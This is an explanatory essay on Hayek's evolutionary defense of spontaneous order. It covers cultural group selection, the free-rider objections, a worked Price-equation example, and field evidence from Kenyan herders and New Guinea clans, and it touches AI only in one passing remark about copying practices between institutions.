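# Hayek's evolutionary defense of spontaneous order and its weaknesses when AI drives selection

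## What is the evolutionary defense of spontaneous order?

A spontaneous order is a pattern of social coordination that arises from many people's actions without anyone designing it. Markets, customary law, money and manners are the usual examples. The idea goes back at least to the Scottish philosophers of the eighteenth century, but its best-known champion is Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), a Vienna-born economist and political philosopher who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1974. Hayek thought people should be slow to replace such orders with planned ones, and one of his reasons was evolutionary. He argued that groups that happened to follow better rules grew, and displaced or absorbed groups with worse ones, so the rules people inherit today have passed a long test. He therefore presumed in favor of inherited rules, including those nobody can justify.

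Language is the everyday example. Nobody invented English. Each speaker just tries to get a point across, copies what seems to work on other people, and once in a while coins something new, and out of this comes a grammar and vocabulary that strangers on different continents can share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, nobody could sensibly call a language optimally efficient, yet languages are highly refined adaptations to what their speakers need. That is roughly the standard Hayek has in mind for morals and law too. (Not everyone who works on Hayek likes the example. diZerega (2025), in *Developing Hayekian Insights on Social Science*, objects to counting language, culture and common law as spontaneous orders, and keeps the term for a special subset of complex adaptive systems. Little hangs on the label here, because Hayek's evolutionary argument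 is about rules, whatever one calls the pattern that results from them.)

Hayek complained that social thought had no proper category for institutions such as language, which exists only because people act but which nobody planned. The ancient Greeks had divided the world into the natural and the artificial, and language is neither. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson supplied the missing description, "the result of human action but not of human design". In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek (1982; first published in three volumes, 1973–1979) contrasts this third category with what he calls constructivism, the belief that institutions serve human purposes only if someone designed them for those purposes. In his account, the followers of Descartes trusted only what they could derive from clear premises, so they replaced an older presumption in favor of established practices with a presumption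 against them. Hayek uses the evolutionary defense to try to restore the older presumption.

### Cultural evolution

Rules aren't good just because nobody designed them. Traffic jams, for example, are also undesigned. Hayek therefore needs a process that would make undesigned rules better than rules picked at random, and he proposes cultural evolution. People learn different rules, practices and beliefs (variation) and pass them on (transmission), and some of these last while others die out (selective retention).

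The general idea that culture evolves is respectable and extends well beyond Hayek's work. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Evolution* defines culture as any socially learned information, from beliefs and skills to institutional rules, and treats social learning as a form of inheritance. Mesoudi (2011), in *Cultural Evolution*, takes the three ingredients directly from Darwin's *Origin of Species*, calling them variation, competition and inheritance. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, observes that culture shows descent with modification, much as living things do, because people build on what earlier generations achieved. There is much less agreement beyond this general idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* finds few signs of consensus on what evolves, after about a century of proposed answers.

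In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), his last book, Hayek argues that cultural evolution selects rules of conduct. These are mostly prohibitions that protect property, contract, honesty, trade and privacy by marking off what each person may decide alone. People can learn these rules by imitating anyone, whereas genes come only from parents, and they also pass on habits acquired during their own lives. The process is therefore far faster than genetic evolution and closer to Lamarck's theory than to Darwin's. Hayek denies that it follows laws of historical development or lets us predict a particular future. He also distances himself from the Social Darwinists, who he thought mistakenly focused on the selection of individuals with better inborn traits instead of the selection of practices.

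Hayek says that cultural evolution "operates largely through group selection". In cultural group selection, a rule spreads because groups that follow it grow, conquer, attract members or are copied more than other groups. Hayek adds that his argument does not depend on whether group selection also happens in biology.

Hayek relies heavily on selection among groups because the rules he most wants to defend are rules that people dislike. Human instincts, in his account, took shape in roving bands of some fifteen to forty people who shared food, pursued common goals and defended their territory against outsiders. The morals of trade conflict with those instincts, since they require people to withhold from needy neighbors what they could sell to strangers. People choosing the rules they liked would have chosen others, so Hayek writes that "these constraints selected us". Religion plays a supporting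 role, since a practice may take many generations to increase a group's numbers, and fear of angry spirits could keep people following it in the meantime.

### The argument in five steps

Hayek never lays the argument out as a list. Put together from the first and eighth chapters of *The Fatal Conceit*, with help from the earlier work, it goes like this:

1. Rules vary by accident. Somebody breaks with custom, usually for private advantage and with no theory about the public benefit. Hayek's examples include barter with outsiders, private property in land, competition with fellow craftsmen and lending at interest, all of which he thinks began as offenses against the morals of the day. He compares such changes to genetic mutations.
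2. Groups with better rules grow, and they absorb or displace the others. They may raise more children, take in outsiders, win wars or find imitators. Hayek admits that displacement has often been bloody but denies that it has to be: newcomers who can get more out of a piece of land can offer its occupants, in return for access, about what the occupants used to earn from it by hard work.
3. The rules that survive therefore tend to be rules that sustain human life.
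4. Nobody fully understands why they work. People follow them out of habit, and the benefits reach strangers whom the rule-follower will never meet.
5. So established rules get the benefit of the doubt, and whoever wants to reform them carries the burden of proof.

The last step in the defense is a presumption in favor of evolved rules. Hayek says an understanding of cultural evolution will tend to "shift the benefit of the doubt to established rules". This conclusion depends a good deal on our ignorance of how the rules work. If people could see what each rule was for, they could judge it directly, without a presumption. Since they mostly can't, a reformer's failure to see the point of a rule is weak evidence that it has none.

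Hayek does not put the inference in terms of probability, but it helps to do so. Call a rule "sustaining" if following it helps a group keep more people alive. Then the survival of a rule is evidence that it is sustaining exactly when

P(survives | sustaining) > P(survives | not sustaining).

The larger the ratio between the two, the stronger the presumption. If luck or a ruler's decree settled which rules lasted, regardless of what the rules did for anyone, the ratio is one and a rule's age is no evidence in its favor. So the argument requires that competition sorted rules reasonably well by their effects on human life, not just that rules competed.

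For Hayek, a reformer can meet the burden of proof by taking one rule at a time and asking whether it fits with the rest of the system and helps to maintain the same overall order. He thinks people must be ready to question every rule in this way, so he is less conservative about reform than his reputation suggests. But he rejects any attempt to stand outside all inherited morality and draw up a new one. People, he writes, "cannot redesign but only further evolve what we do not fully comprehend". In *The Fatal Conceit* he again allows people to use reason to criticize and reject traditional institutions, provided they proceed piecemeal and with some humility.

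The two books differ in how much weight they give to population growth. In the epilogue to *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek guesses that successful groups expanded "perhaps less by more rapid procreation than by the attraction of outsiders". The 1988 book treats population growth as central and devotes a whole chapter to it.

### Population as the measure of success

The second step needs a definition of "better", because without one the argument is only a tautology that the rules that spread are the rules that spread. Hayek uses a population criterion, which measures the evolutionary success of an order by the number of human lives it can sustain. He writes that the "numbers kept alive by differing systems of rules" decide which system will dominate.

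The earliest clear statement of the group argument that Hayek knew of came from the British social scientist Alexander Carr-Saunders, who wrote in 1922 that groups with the most advantageous customs would have the edge in the struggle with their neighbors. Carr-Saunders stressed that customs can restrict population, but Hayek chose to explain population growth, and his explanation was economic. Secure property and exchange let people specialize. Specialists produce more, so the same land can feed more people, and a denser population makes room for further specialties. Thomas Malthus had expected extra workers to drive down output per worker, which Hayek considers a fair approximation for an economy of near-identical farm laborers. But when people bring different skills, he argues, returns to labor can rise as the population grows.

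Hayek argues that capitalism did not impoverish the proletariat, because most proletarians would never have lived without the work and tools that other people's capital provided. He also warns against judging growth by average income. Suppose a hundred people earn 10 each. Their order grows until they earn 11 each and it also supports another hundred people, who earn 5 each and would not otherwise be alive. Average income has fallen from 10 to 8, though nobody has become poorer, and by the population criterion the order has succeeded because it keeps more people alive.

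Hayek makes several qualifications that are easy to miss in such a polemical book. He says evolution tends to maximize the prospective stream of future lives, of which the number alive at any moment is only a part. Some people therefore count for more than others, such as a good hunter, a fertile mother, or a doctor whose death would lead to the deaths of many patients. He also acknowledges that the practices that helped groups multiply may have included infanticide and the abandonment of the old and sick. He is describing what was selected, and declines to say that adding to the number of human beings is good in any absolute sense.

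Hayek also expected the great expansion to end. By the figures he used, annual population growth in the developing regions had peaked at around 2.4 percent in the mid-1960s and had since fallen to about 2.1 percent, and he noted that no fairly wealthy group was still multiplying quickly. This fits his criterion a little awkwardly, since the people who have followed the rules of commerce longest have the fewest children. Hayek replied that the growth happens at the edges of the market order. In the shanty towns around Mexico City, Cairo or Calcutta, people who have only half adopted the morals of the market live off the opportunities that its core provides, and gradually take over its customs. If that is right, much of what "multiplication" seems to describe is the attraction of newcomers, and the guess he made in the 1970s was perhaps the better one.

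The chapter ends with a practical argument that resembles the presumption but is distinct from it. Hayek says that so many people already exist that only a market economy can keep most of them alive. He concludes that we have a duty to resist creeds that would destroy its basic principles, unless we are willing to condemn millions to starve. This argument rests on a moral premise that nearly everyone accepts, that mass starvation is terrible, and on a factual claim about what markets can do and planners cannot. It hardly depends on how the rules arose. A reader could therefore reject everything Hayek says about group selection and still find the warning convincing, or accept the evolutionary story but doubt that the alternatives would be so deadly.

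### What Hayek does not claim

Hayek argues that the "extended order", his name for cooperation among vast numbers of strangers, could not continue without the particular traditions he has listed, and that discarding them would doom a large part of mankind to poverty and death. He does not claim that the results of the group selection of traditions are "necessarily 'good'", any more than he claims moral value for other long-time survivors such as cockroaches. Bertrand Russell had objected early in the twentieth century that if evolutionary ethics were sound, people ought not to care what course evolution took, since whatever happened would prove to be best. Hayek replies that this is a simple misunderstanding, and that he has no intention of committing the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that something is good from the fact that it exists or evolved.

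Hayek concedes more a few pages earlier. He says we cannot conclude from evolutionary premises alone that every evolved rule helps the people who follow it survive and multiply. We still need economic analysis to show how rules that emerge spontaneously tend to promote human survival. Evolved rules also remain open to criticism, if only because coercion has so often interfered with selection, as when rulers preserved old rules and blocked new ones. He notes that competition is beneficial only where competitors observe rules and do not use physical force. He even grants that a history of how capitalism emerged cannot prove that market institutions are superior.

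One can deny that evolved rules are always good and still accept that they have survival value. But denying that they always have survival value undermines the third step of the argument. The evolutionary story then cannot support the conclusion by itself, and each rule needs its own economic analysis.

Hayek is even more cautious about happiness in the earlier *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. He rejects attempts to build a prescriptive ethics on evolution, and says he has carefully avoided equating evolution with progress, because he considers evolution necessary for progress but perhaps not sufficient. The rules that modern people have learned to obey made enormous population growth possible, but he is "not so certain" that they also increased anyone's pleasure.

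With Hayek's disclaimers, the argument supports a default that evidence can overturn. Hayek sometimes goes well beyond this. Late in the population chapter, he writes that there is no real point in asking whether the actions that help mankind multiply are really good, and that our wishes in the matter are largely irrelevant. But the more careful version of the argument is stronger, and it is the one that deserves testing.

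Hayek comes closest to a test of welfare when he looks at what people choose. He thinks speculation probably can't settle whether people are better off civilized, but we can observe what they do when they have the option. Peasants moved to the industrial towns, and poor people in the Third World move to shanty towns, so he infers that people will usually choose civilization if they can. This evidence comes from people who can compare two ways of life and move from one to the other, not from group selection.

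### The knowledge argument

Hayek's other defense of undesigned order, the knowledge argument, is older and much better known among economists. He claims that no planner can gather the dispersed knowledge that prices and customs put to use. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, starts from the observation that the facts an economy runs on are always scattered among many people, who know that a certain machine is standing idle, a ship will sail half empty, or a supplier is unreliable. Most of this is knowledge of passing local circumstances. It cannot go into statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences may matter a great deal to the "man on the spot".

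In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a source of supply disappears, and the price rises. Users of tin economize and some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too, so the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the original event. By responding to prices, all these people act on information that hardly any of them have, without needing to know whether demand rose or supply fell.

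In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, a faster computer would not solve the planner's problem, because much of the relevant information does not exist until buyers and sellers make their offers.

None of this refers to groups, their growth or their displacement. Tin prices would carry the same information if someone had invented the price system last year and a parliament had voted to adopt it. Hayek also wrote the essay on knowledge fifteen years before evolutionary themes entered his published social theory. Caldwell (2000), in *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*, finds that they entered with *The Constitution of Liberty* in 1960, after a decade in which Hayek had worked on psychology and complex systems.

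In *The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek separates the knowledge argument for markets from the evolutionary one. He wants to preserve markets because they are better at using dispersed knowledge. He says this raises the further question of how people acquired such an order when both their instincts and their reasoning rebel against it, and he answers it with cultural evolution. Both arguments appeal to human ignorance. In the first, a planner does not know particular facts, such as where an idle machine is, and in the second, a reformer does not know what an inherited rule does.

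So each argument fills a gap in the other. The knowledge argument is strongest for prices and the property rules that make them possible, where it supplies much of the economic analysis that Hayek says the evolutionary story needs. It offers little guidance on whether a society should keep its inherited customs of marriage, punishment or religious observance. The case for keeping those customs depends largely on the evolutionary argument, and a reader convinced by the example of tin has no reason yet to defer to them.

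### Where the argument can fail

Group selection may not work as Hayek describes. It has to be strong enough to sort rules by their effects on human life, and critics doubt that it is, for several reasons. Caldwell lists, among the standard complaints, that biologists have discredited group selection on grounds that also apply to the social sciences. If the critics are right, a rule's survival is poor evidence even that the rule keeps people alive.

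The other weak point is the link from survival to welfare. Hayek's critics object to his population criterion because selection could work just as he supposes and still favor rules that produce large populations of people whose lives go badly. An old rule would then have succeeded at something that the people living under it might have no reason to want.

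## Does selection between groups explain which rules survive?

Many of the rules Hayek defends require their followers to give something up. An honest trader passes up profits that a cheat would take, and much of the benefit goes to people the trader will never meet. Hayek says such rules survived because honest groups did better than dishonest ones. But a cheat living among honest people also does well, and may do best of all.

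### The free-rider objection

Vanberg (1986), in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules*, grants Hayek that people in groups with good rules are better off than people in groups with bad ones. But he objects that individuals have to adopt and practice the rules, and a free rider, who benefits from other people's rule-following without sharing the burden, does better than everyone else in the same group. Vanberg sees in such rules "a within-group disadvantage for those who actually practice them", in a passage quoted by Zywicki (2000) in *Was Hayek Right About Group Selection After All?* Biologists had raised the same objection about self-sacrificing animals. Richard Dawkins, for instance, argued that a single selfish rebel in a group of altruists would leave more offspring than the rest, and that after some generations the group would be no more altruistic than any other.

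The objection applies only to rules that leave individuals worse off for following them. By Hayek's own account, the morals of trade with strangers are largely of this kind. The objection doesn't apply to driving on the correct side of the road, because nobody gains by breaking that rule, or to honesty between two merchants who deal with each other every month, because both have selfish reasons to be honest.

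A year later, Steele argued in *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Group Selection* that selection among groups is also too slow. It happens only as whole groups grow or die, while selection among individuals goes on all the time. So a trait that helps the group but harms the individuals who have it will normally dwindle inside every group before the successful groups can spread it. Hayek often pointed out that culture evolves much faster than genes, but Steele thought this made the problem worse. Selection requires traits to stay much the same from one round to the next, so it cannot work properly on rules that a group keeps changing.

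Steele compares rules to fleas. Groups with less harmful fleas presumably have a slightly better chance of survival, yet nobody concludes that the fleas people inherited from their ancestors must be useful to them. Parasites pass between hosts so easily that their survival hardly depends on the fate of any one group of hosts, and customs also spread easily from person to person.

### Two replies

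Hodgson (1991), in *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Evolution*, defended group selection against Vanberg but used it to argue against Hayek's politics. According to Zywicki, Hodgson thinks selection can act on groups and, at higher levels, on forms of ownership, kinds of market and whole economic systems. Hayek assumed a single market structure within which groups compete. But selection can act on economic systems only if several kinds coexist, and Hodgson takes this to favor a mixed economy of market and nonmarket institutions.

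The first half of this seems right, because an evolutionary defense of market rules requires that those rules once competed with alternatives. The second half follows less clearly, because the variety could just as well exist between countries, each with a fairly pure system.

Zywicki objects to the mixed economy for a different reason. He thinks a welfare state empowers free riders, so he expects countries with one to lose out to countries without one. This is the weakest part of his essay. Elsewhere in the essay he argues that how much group selection matters is an empirical question, but here he settles the question by classifying welfare benefits as free riding. In 2000 he also expected the "imminent bankruptcy" of welfare states, most of which still exist.

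He is more persuasive on the free-rider objection. In his view, group selection can work if a rule benefits the group enough, if the rule can spread to new populations, and if the group can limit free riding without having to eliminate it. Business firms meet these conditions. Some employees live off their colleagues' work, but supervisors keep shirking in check, and firms that control it well displace firms that control it badly.

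His best example comes from egg farming. Farmers traditionally put together the individual hens that laid the most eggs, but some of those hens ranked highest because they bullied their neighbors into laying less. When researchers bred from the most productive groups instead, annual egg production rose by 160 percent in six generations. The hens also became less aggressive, and fewer of them died. So selection among groups can be fast and strong, but in this case the researchers chose which groups bred, and nobody made that choice for human groups in history.

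### The Price equation

The free-rider objection and the replies to it describe two forces that pull in opposite directions. An equation published by the American geneticist George Price in 1970 separates them exactly:

w̄ × Δp̄ = Cov(w_g, p_g) + E(w_g × Δp_g)

Here p_g is the share of rule-followers in group g, and w_g is the group's fitness, the average number of successors per member (children, or converts if the rule spreads by learning). A bar marks an average over the whole population, and Δ marks a change over one generation. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if groups with a larger share of rule-followers tend to have higher fitness. E is an average over groups, weighted by their initial size.

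In words, the change in the rule's overall share, multiplied by average fitness, equals the between-group effect plus the within-group effect. Vanberg's objection amounts to the claim that the within-group effect is negative for a rule that lowers its followers' fitness. That is correct, but the between-group effect can be positive and large enough to outweigh it.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B follow the rule. Each person's fitness is 1 plus 0.5 times the share of their group that follows the rule, minus 0.1 if they follow it themselves.

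| | Group A | Group B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Fitness of a follower | 1.3 | 1.0 | |
| Fitness of a non-follower | 1.4 | 1.1 | |
| Followers one generation later | 104 of 132 (78.8%) | 20 of 108 (18.5%) | 124 of 240 (51.7%) |

Rule-breakers have higher fitness than rule-followers in both groups, so the rule's share falls within each. Its overall share still rises from 50 to 51.7 percent because group A grows much faster. In the equation, the between-group term is 0.036 and the within-group term is −0.016. Their sum, 0.020, divided by the average fitness of 1.2, gives a rise of about 1.7 percentage points.

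If people move between the groups until the shares are 55 and 45 percent, and nothing else changes, the between-group term shrinks to 0.001 while the within-group term grows in size to about −0.025. After one generation, the rule's share has fallen from 50 to 48.0 percent. The rule is as useful as before and no more burdensome to follow, but its share falls because the two groups have become too similar for its benefits to go mainly to the people who follow it.

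The condition has a simple form. A statistic called F_ST measures how much of the total variation in a trait lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mix, and 1 if each group is uniform and they have nothing in common. If b is the benefit (0.5 here) and c is the cost (0.1), the between-group term equals (b − c) times the variance of the groups' shares, the within-group term equals −c times the average of p_g(1 − p_g), and a little algebra shows that the rule gains ground exactly when

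F_ST > c / b.

In the example, F_ST has to exceed 0.2. It is 0.36 when the shares are 80 and 20 percent, and 0.01 when they are 55 and 45 percent. It reaches 0.2 when they are about 72 and 28 percent.

Even in the favorable case, the rule's gains don't last if the same two groups continue. The rule's overall share rises to about 59 percent by the eighth generation and then falls, because group A now makes up most of the population and its free riders are still multiplying. The rule can keep its gains only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups or removes the advantage of breaking the rule.

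None of this is evidence that group selection happened. The Price equation is true of any population by definition, and a calculation using individual fitness alone would give the same 51.7 percent. The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that a new level of selection needlessly complicates the theory. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich replies that such accounting systems are equivalent in a sense, but argues that they are not equally useful for any particular problem. Dividing the population into groups is useful for Hayek's problem because it shows that we need to look for groups that differ and stay different.

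### What keeps groups different

Genetic differences between groups fall short of this standard because migrants bring their genes with them, and a little intermarriage soon evens out the differences. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) cites an analysis of 27 neighboring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which the largest genetic F_ST was 0.002. By the formula above, a costly trait would need a benefit 500 times its cost to spread at that level.

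But migrants can give up their customs and adopt those of their hosts. If they do, each group's rules can stay distinct even as people move between groups. In ASU News' *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020), Mathew explains that "culture allows groups to be different and, therefore, to compete". So Hayek was right to insist that his argument didn't depend on how biologists settled their dispute over group selection. The objection that biology discredited it applies to culture only if cultures mix as readily as genes.

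Punishment also helps, by removing the advantage of breaking the rule. If people in the example fine every rule-breaker 0.1, the within-group term drops to zero, and any difference between the groups is enough for the rule to spread. According to Handley and Mathew, Turkana men in northern Kenya beat and fine warriors in their age group who show cowardice on a cattle raid.

People can also free ride by leaving the punishing to others. Zywicki answers that punishing often burdens the punishers very little but hurts the offender severely, and that groups can give the job to a church or a court. Perote-Peña (2025), in *F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science*, thinks a full answer also needs conformity. If people copy the majority, each group becomes more uniform and more different from other groups, and a group can build up enough punishers that none of them bears much of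 the burden.

These are good replies to Vanberg, but they also weaken Hayek's case. As Perote-Peña notes, a group with enough willing punishers can enforce any arbitrary norm. Conformity and punishment will preserve a foolish taboo as effectively as a rule against theft, so a rule's long survival within one society is hardly evidence that it does any good. Only competition between societies could have sorted good rules from bad ones, and how much it did so depends on how often societies with different rules displaced each other.

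### How fast do groups replace one another?

The best-known attempt to measure selection between groups draws on ethnographers' records of warfare among many small societies in New Guinea. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used those records in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* to estimate how often groups went extinct. Turchin reports their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, 18 percent of clans disappeared in a 25-year generation. Across the peoples studied, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 percent per generation, with a median of 16.7 percent.

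Soltis and colleagues calculated that even at these high rates, a rule that benefits groups would take 500 to 1,000 years, or 20 to 40 generations, to spread to most of them. Selection between groups could therefore have shaped the morals of farming peoples over the past ten thousand years, but it is too slow to explain anything that spread in a century or two, as much of modern commercial and political life did.

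Turchin, who studies the rise of large states and thinks warfare drove it, doubts that the New Guinea figures measure the right thing, because clans were dying out but cultures mostly weren't. When a clan lost a war, most of its members typically scattered and joined other clans where they had relatives. The winners and losers usually belonged to the same people and spoke the same language. New Guinea still has more than a thousand languages, which suggests that one cultural group seldom eliminated another. Turchin concludes that cultural group selection there was very weak despite all the fighting.

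The Price equation supports this objection. If neighboring clans share nearly all their norms, the between-group term stays close to zero no matter how many clans die out. The estimate of 500 to 1,000 years then applies to small, culturally similar groups, and selection between whole cultures in that terrain should be slower still. It may have been faster on open grassland. Turchin contrasts New Guinea with the Eurasian steppe, where a handful of Iranian-speaking, Turkic, Mongolic and finally Russian groups spread their languages over thousands of kilometers.

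### The wider evidence and its critics

In a long 2016 review, proponents of cultural group selection argued that people pass on norms accurately enough for culture to act as a system of inheritance, that neighboring groups differ a good deal in their norms, and that these differences often affect which groups win wars, attract converts or prosper in business. They admitted that they couldn't say precisely how much group selection contributed to cooperation compared with other causes.

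In one of the many commentaries on the review, *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca*, Gomila reported that fieldwork in two highly multi-ethnic regions failed to bear out two central predictions of the theory. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), who are among the theory's main architects, had written much earlier that selection among tribes can't account for human cooperation by itself, since there is much conflict within tribes and people have also cooperated on a far larger scale than the tribe. Hayek is concerned with cooperation on that larger scale.

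Handley and Mathew considered most of this evidence indirect, so they went to northern Kenya for a more direct test. They studied four herding peoples, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who compete for pasture, wells and livestock and sometimes kill one another in raids.

Two imaginary norms illustrate the prediction. Norm X forbids stealing livestock from anyone who shares the norm, while norm Y forbids stealing it only from relatives. Each norm spreads among people who learn from one another, but followers of X live in peace with many more of their neighbors, so their population should grow at the expense of the other. A lone follower of Y can't get the same peace by switching to X, because everyone else in the population would go on stealing. If this kind of selection has occurred, cooperation should follow cultural boundaries, with people more willing to help strangers from culturally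 similar groups than strangers from groups with different norms.

They interviewed 793 people from nine clans. To measure cultural difference, they asked 759 of them whether they agreed with 49 statements about matters such as raiding, punishment and family life. To measure cooperation, they used 16 short stories in which a character could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing an animal, and asked respondents whether the character had acted rightly. The stranger could be from the same clan, another clan of the same people, or another people.

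Cultural F_ST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples, compared with 0.002 to 0.058 between clans and between territorial sections of the Turkana. Under the simple formula above, selection between whole peoples could spread a costly norm if its benefit were about 5 to 12 times its cost. For selection between clans or territorial sections, the benefit would have to be about 17 to 500 times the cost.

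The results matched the prediction. When the cultural F_ST between two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the probability that a respondent endorsed the cooperative act fell by nearly half. Norms about raiding predicted cooperation best, which makes sense if much of the selection between groups happened through raids. Geographic distance had no significant effect.

That last finding needs some caution because distance and cultural difference had a correlation of 0.93 in this sample, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Handley and Mathew reply that raiding norms were the least tied to distance and still predicted cooperation most strongly. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

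They also consider whether people might have worked out these norms for their own benefit, without selection among groups. In one Turkana area, cattle raids cause 20 percent of male deaths. Herders know this well, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace. Yet the norms still encourage raids on other peoples while deterring raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana. It is hard to see why people making rules in their own interest would discourage only raids on fellow Turkana.

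This is probably the best field evidence for the theory among the studies described here, but it covers only one point in time. Nobody observed groups growing or shrinking because of their norms. The answers concern what people approve of in stories, which may differ from what they do. One result also points to deliberate choice. The Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with other Rendille clans, although they have more in common culturally with the clans. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, while the Samburu are stronger. Handley and Mathew suggest that the elders may have discussed the matter and decided to stay on good terms with the Samburu.

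Later studies have used historical data. In a July 2020 study, Turchin, Thomas Currie and others mapped the largest societies of Africa and Eurasia over 3,000 years. Large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and where warfare was more intense. The researchers measured warfare by distance from the steppe, the home of mounted raiders, so the test depends on how well that distance reflects the intensity of warfare. They found no effect from the land's natural potential for farming. In 2021, Turchin and Sergey Gavrilets reviewed results from a large databank of past societies and found long periods of apparent stability broken by rapid change. They attributed the large changes mainly to interactions between societies, including war, cultural exchange and the copying of successful neighbors.

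Both studies support the idea that competition between societies matters, but they are about the size and complexity of states. They provide little evidence on whether property, contract or honest dealing gave any society an edge. Grouping war with copying also hides a difference that matters a great deal for Hayek.

### Conquest, migration and imitation

Hayek never settled on one route by which successful groups spread their rules. Steele objects that each route has difficulties and that they can work against one another. Perote-Peña replies that current models of cultural evolution also allow for all of them, and that different routes may have mattered at different times. That is a fair defense of the theory's coherence, but the routes need different conditions, and what a rule's survival means depends on the route by which it spread.

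Conquest can sort rules only if the rules help decide who wins and the losers then adopt the winners' rules. Losers often don't. Steele mentions the Scandinavian conquerors of Normandy, whose grandchildren spoke only Norman French, partly because local women brought them up. Rough peoples have also repeatedly conquered more productive ones. If a rule spread by conquest, we can infer that it helped its followers fight, or at least didn't keep them from winning.

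Population growth can select between groups without war, but it doesn't reliably favor commercial societies. Steele points out that through much of history cities had fewer births than the surrounding countryside, and many needed steady migration from rural areas to maintain their populations.

Migration can select rules only if people know that life is better elsewhere, are able to move there, and adopt the rules of the place they move to. If they keep their old rules, migration merely mixes the groups, as in the version of the example with shares of 55 and 45 percent. By Hayek's account, newcomers in shanty towns do change their rules, and selection through migration can work within a lifetime or two.

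Imitation is the fastest way for rules to spread between groups, but also the hardest to reconcile with Hayek's theory. Steele points out that members of one group must learn about another, judge it to be more successful, form a theory of which practices made it so, and copy enough of them correctly. The cargo cults of the Pacific copied Western practices based on a mistaken theory of what had made the West rich, while Japan made better choices about what to copy. In both cases, people used reason to pick practices one at a time. Hayek wanted a process that selected whole systems of rules together and could produce good rules without anyone understanding them.

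Steele offers the bicycle as a better model of how institutions evolve. Nobody could have designed the modern bicycle from scratch, because it came out of generations of trial and error and embodies more knowledge than any one person has. But riders and builders could tell at each stage whether a change was an improvement, so better designs could spread without nations that had worse bicycles dying out. He thinks private property developed in much the same way, because people in many places found that it worked.

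He supports this with the macaques of Koshima in Japan. One monkey began washing sweet potatoes in the sea, others copied it, and the habit spread through most of the troop without any group dying out or displacing another. The example shows how quickly a useful habit can spread without selection among groups. But the monkeys washed their potatoes because each got cleaner food, and the free-rider problem arises with rules that require individuals to sacrifice for the group. The example doesn't explain those rules. Norms like those of the Turkana, which require men to risk their lives on raids for benefits that the whole community shares, are harder to explain with the bicycle model.

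### What is left of Hayek's mechanism

Perote-Peña considers Hayek's evolutionary ideas "almost prophetic", with some justification. Hayek proposed cultural group selection when biologists were turning against all forms of group selection, and researchers who seldom cite him have since built models in which it works. The free-rider objection no longer looks decisive, because groups can overcome free riding by punishing rule-breakers and absorbing newcomers.

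In the newer theory, the biologist David Sloan Wilson defines a group as the individuals who benefit from a trait together, whether or not they live near one another. Perote-Peña finds this scientifically dubious because it makes group selection important by definition, so no experiment could count against it. Hayek's argument needs groups that one can identify before finding out who gained, such as the Turkana and the Samburu.

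If the competing groups are peoples who share a culture, the evidence supports only a fairly modest version of Hayek's mechanism. Selection among cultures probably helped spread norms of cooperation within these peoples, over many centuries, in places where many of them competed hard. The evidence doesn't support the larger claim that the rules of the modern market order succeeded because the groups that stumbled on them grew. Steele gives the English constitution as a counterexample. There was only one England, and its constitution changed through the theories, quarrels and improvisations of the people who lived there, not through competition among thousands of separate Englands in which the less efficient ones died off.

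The presumption in favor of evolved rules should therefore be stronger for some rules than for others. It rests on a ratio of survival chances, which could be large for a norm against theft within the community, since many separate peoples have kept that norm for a very long time. For a country's banking law or land registration system, cultural group selection has had too little time and too few separate trials to move the ratio far from one. These institutions may still be excellent, but if so, it is because people could see how they worked or because the knowledge argument applies to them.

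Steele observes that the piecemeal reform Hayek recommends also produces rules that no selection among groups has tested. An adjusted rule may be consistent with the other rules, but a set of morals that helped a group survive could have been full of contradictions, and making it consistent might remove something that mattered.

Cultural group selection needs separate groups, but in Hayek's history the extended order grew by joining them together. Steele points out that the benefits of a world economy can't have selected the rules that made it possible, because those benefits arrived only after the groups had lost their independence. Since then, countries have traded, borrowed and copied so much that they no longer provide independent trials. AI systems would make this problem worse if they copied practices between institutions at machine speed. So even where group selection gives people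 a reason to trust a rule inherited from separate peoples, that reason is much weaker for rules that arose after those peoples had merged into a single market.

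## Do the rules that spread serve the people who follow them?

Even if Hayek was right that competition between groups selected every inherited rule, including banking law, it would still matter what the competition selected them for. The researchers who bred hens in groups wanted more eggs. Their hens also fought less and survived better, but only because fighting had been reducing egg production. The same method would have produced miserable hens if misery had made them lay more.

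### Rules that spread like viruses

A 1989 symposium on *The Fatal Conceit* in *The Humane Studies Review* drew criticism even from people who shared much of Hayek's outlook. The most radical objection came from the British economist Robert Sugden, in *The Evolution of the Market*. Sugden agrees that no designer could have built anything comparable to the market. But evolution favors whatever gets copied most, and he doesn't think that is a reason to leave its results alone. Hayek tried to link copying to human good through population, arguing that rules that feed more people gain more followers. Sugden doubts this link because, he writes, the theory has to explain the "survival and replication of rules, and not of people at all". A rule could spread without benefiting its followers, just as many deadly viruses replicate very successfully in human populations.

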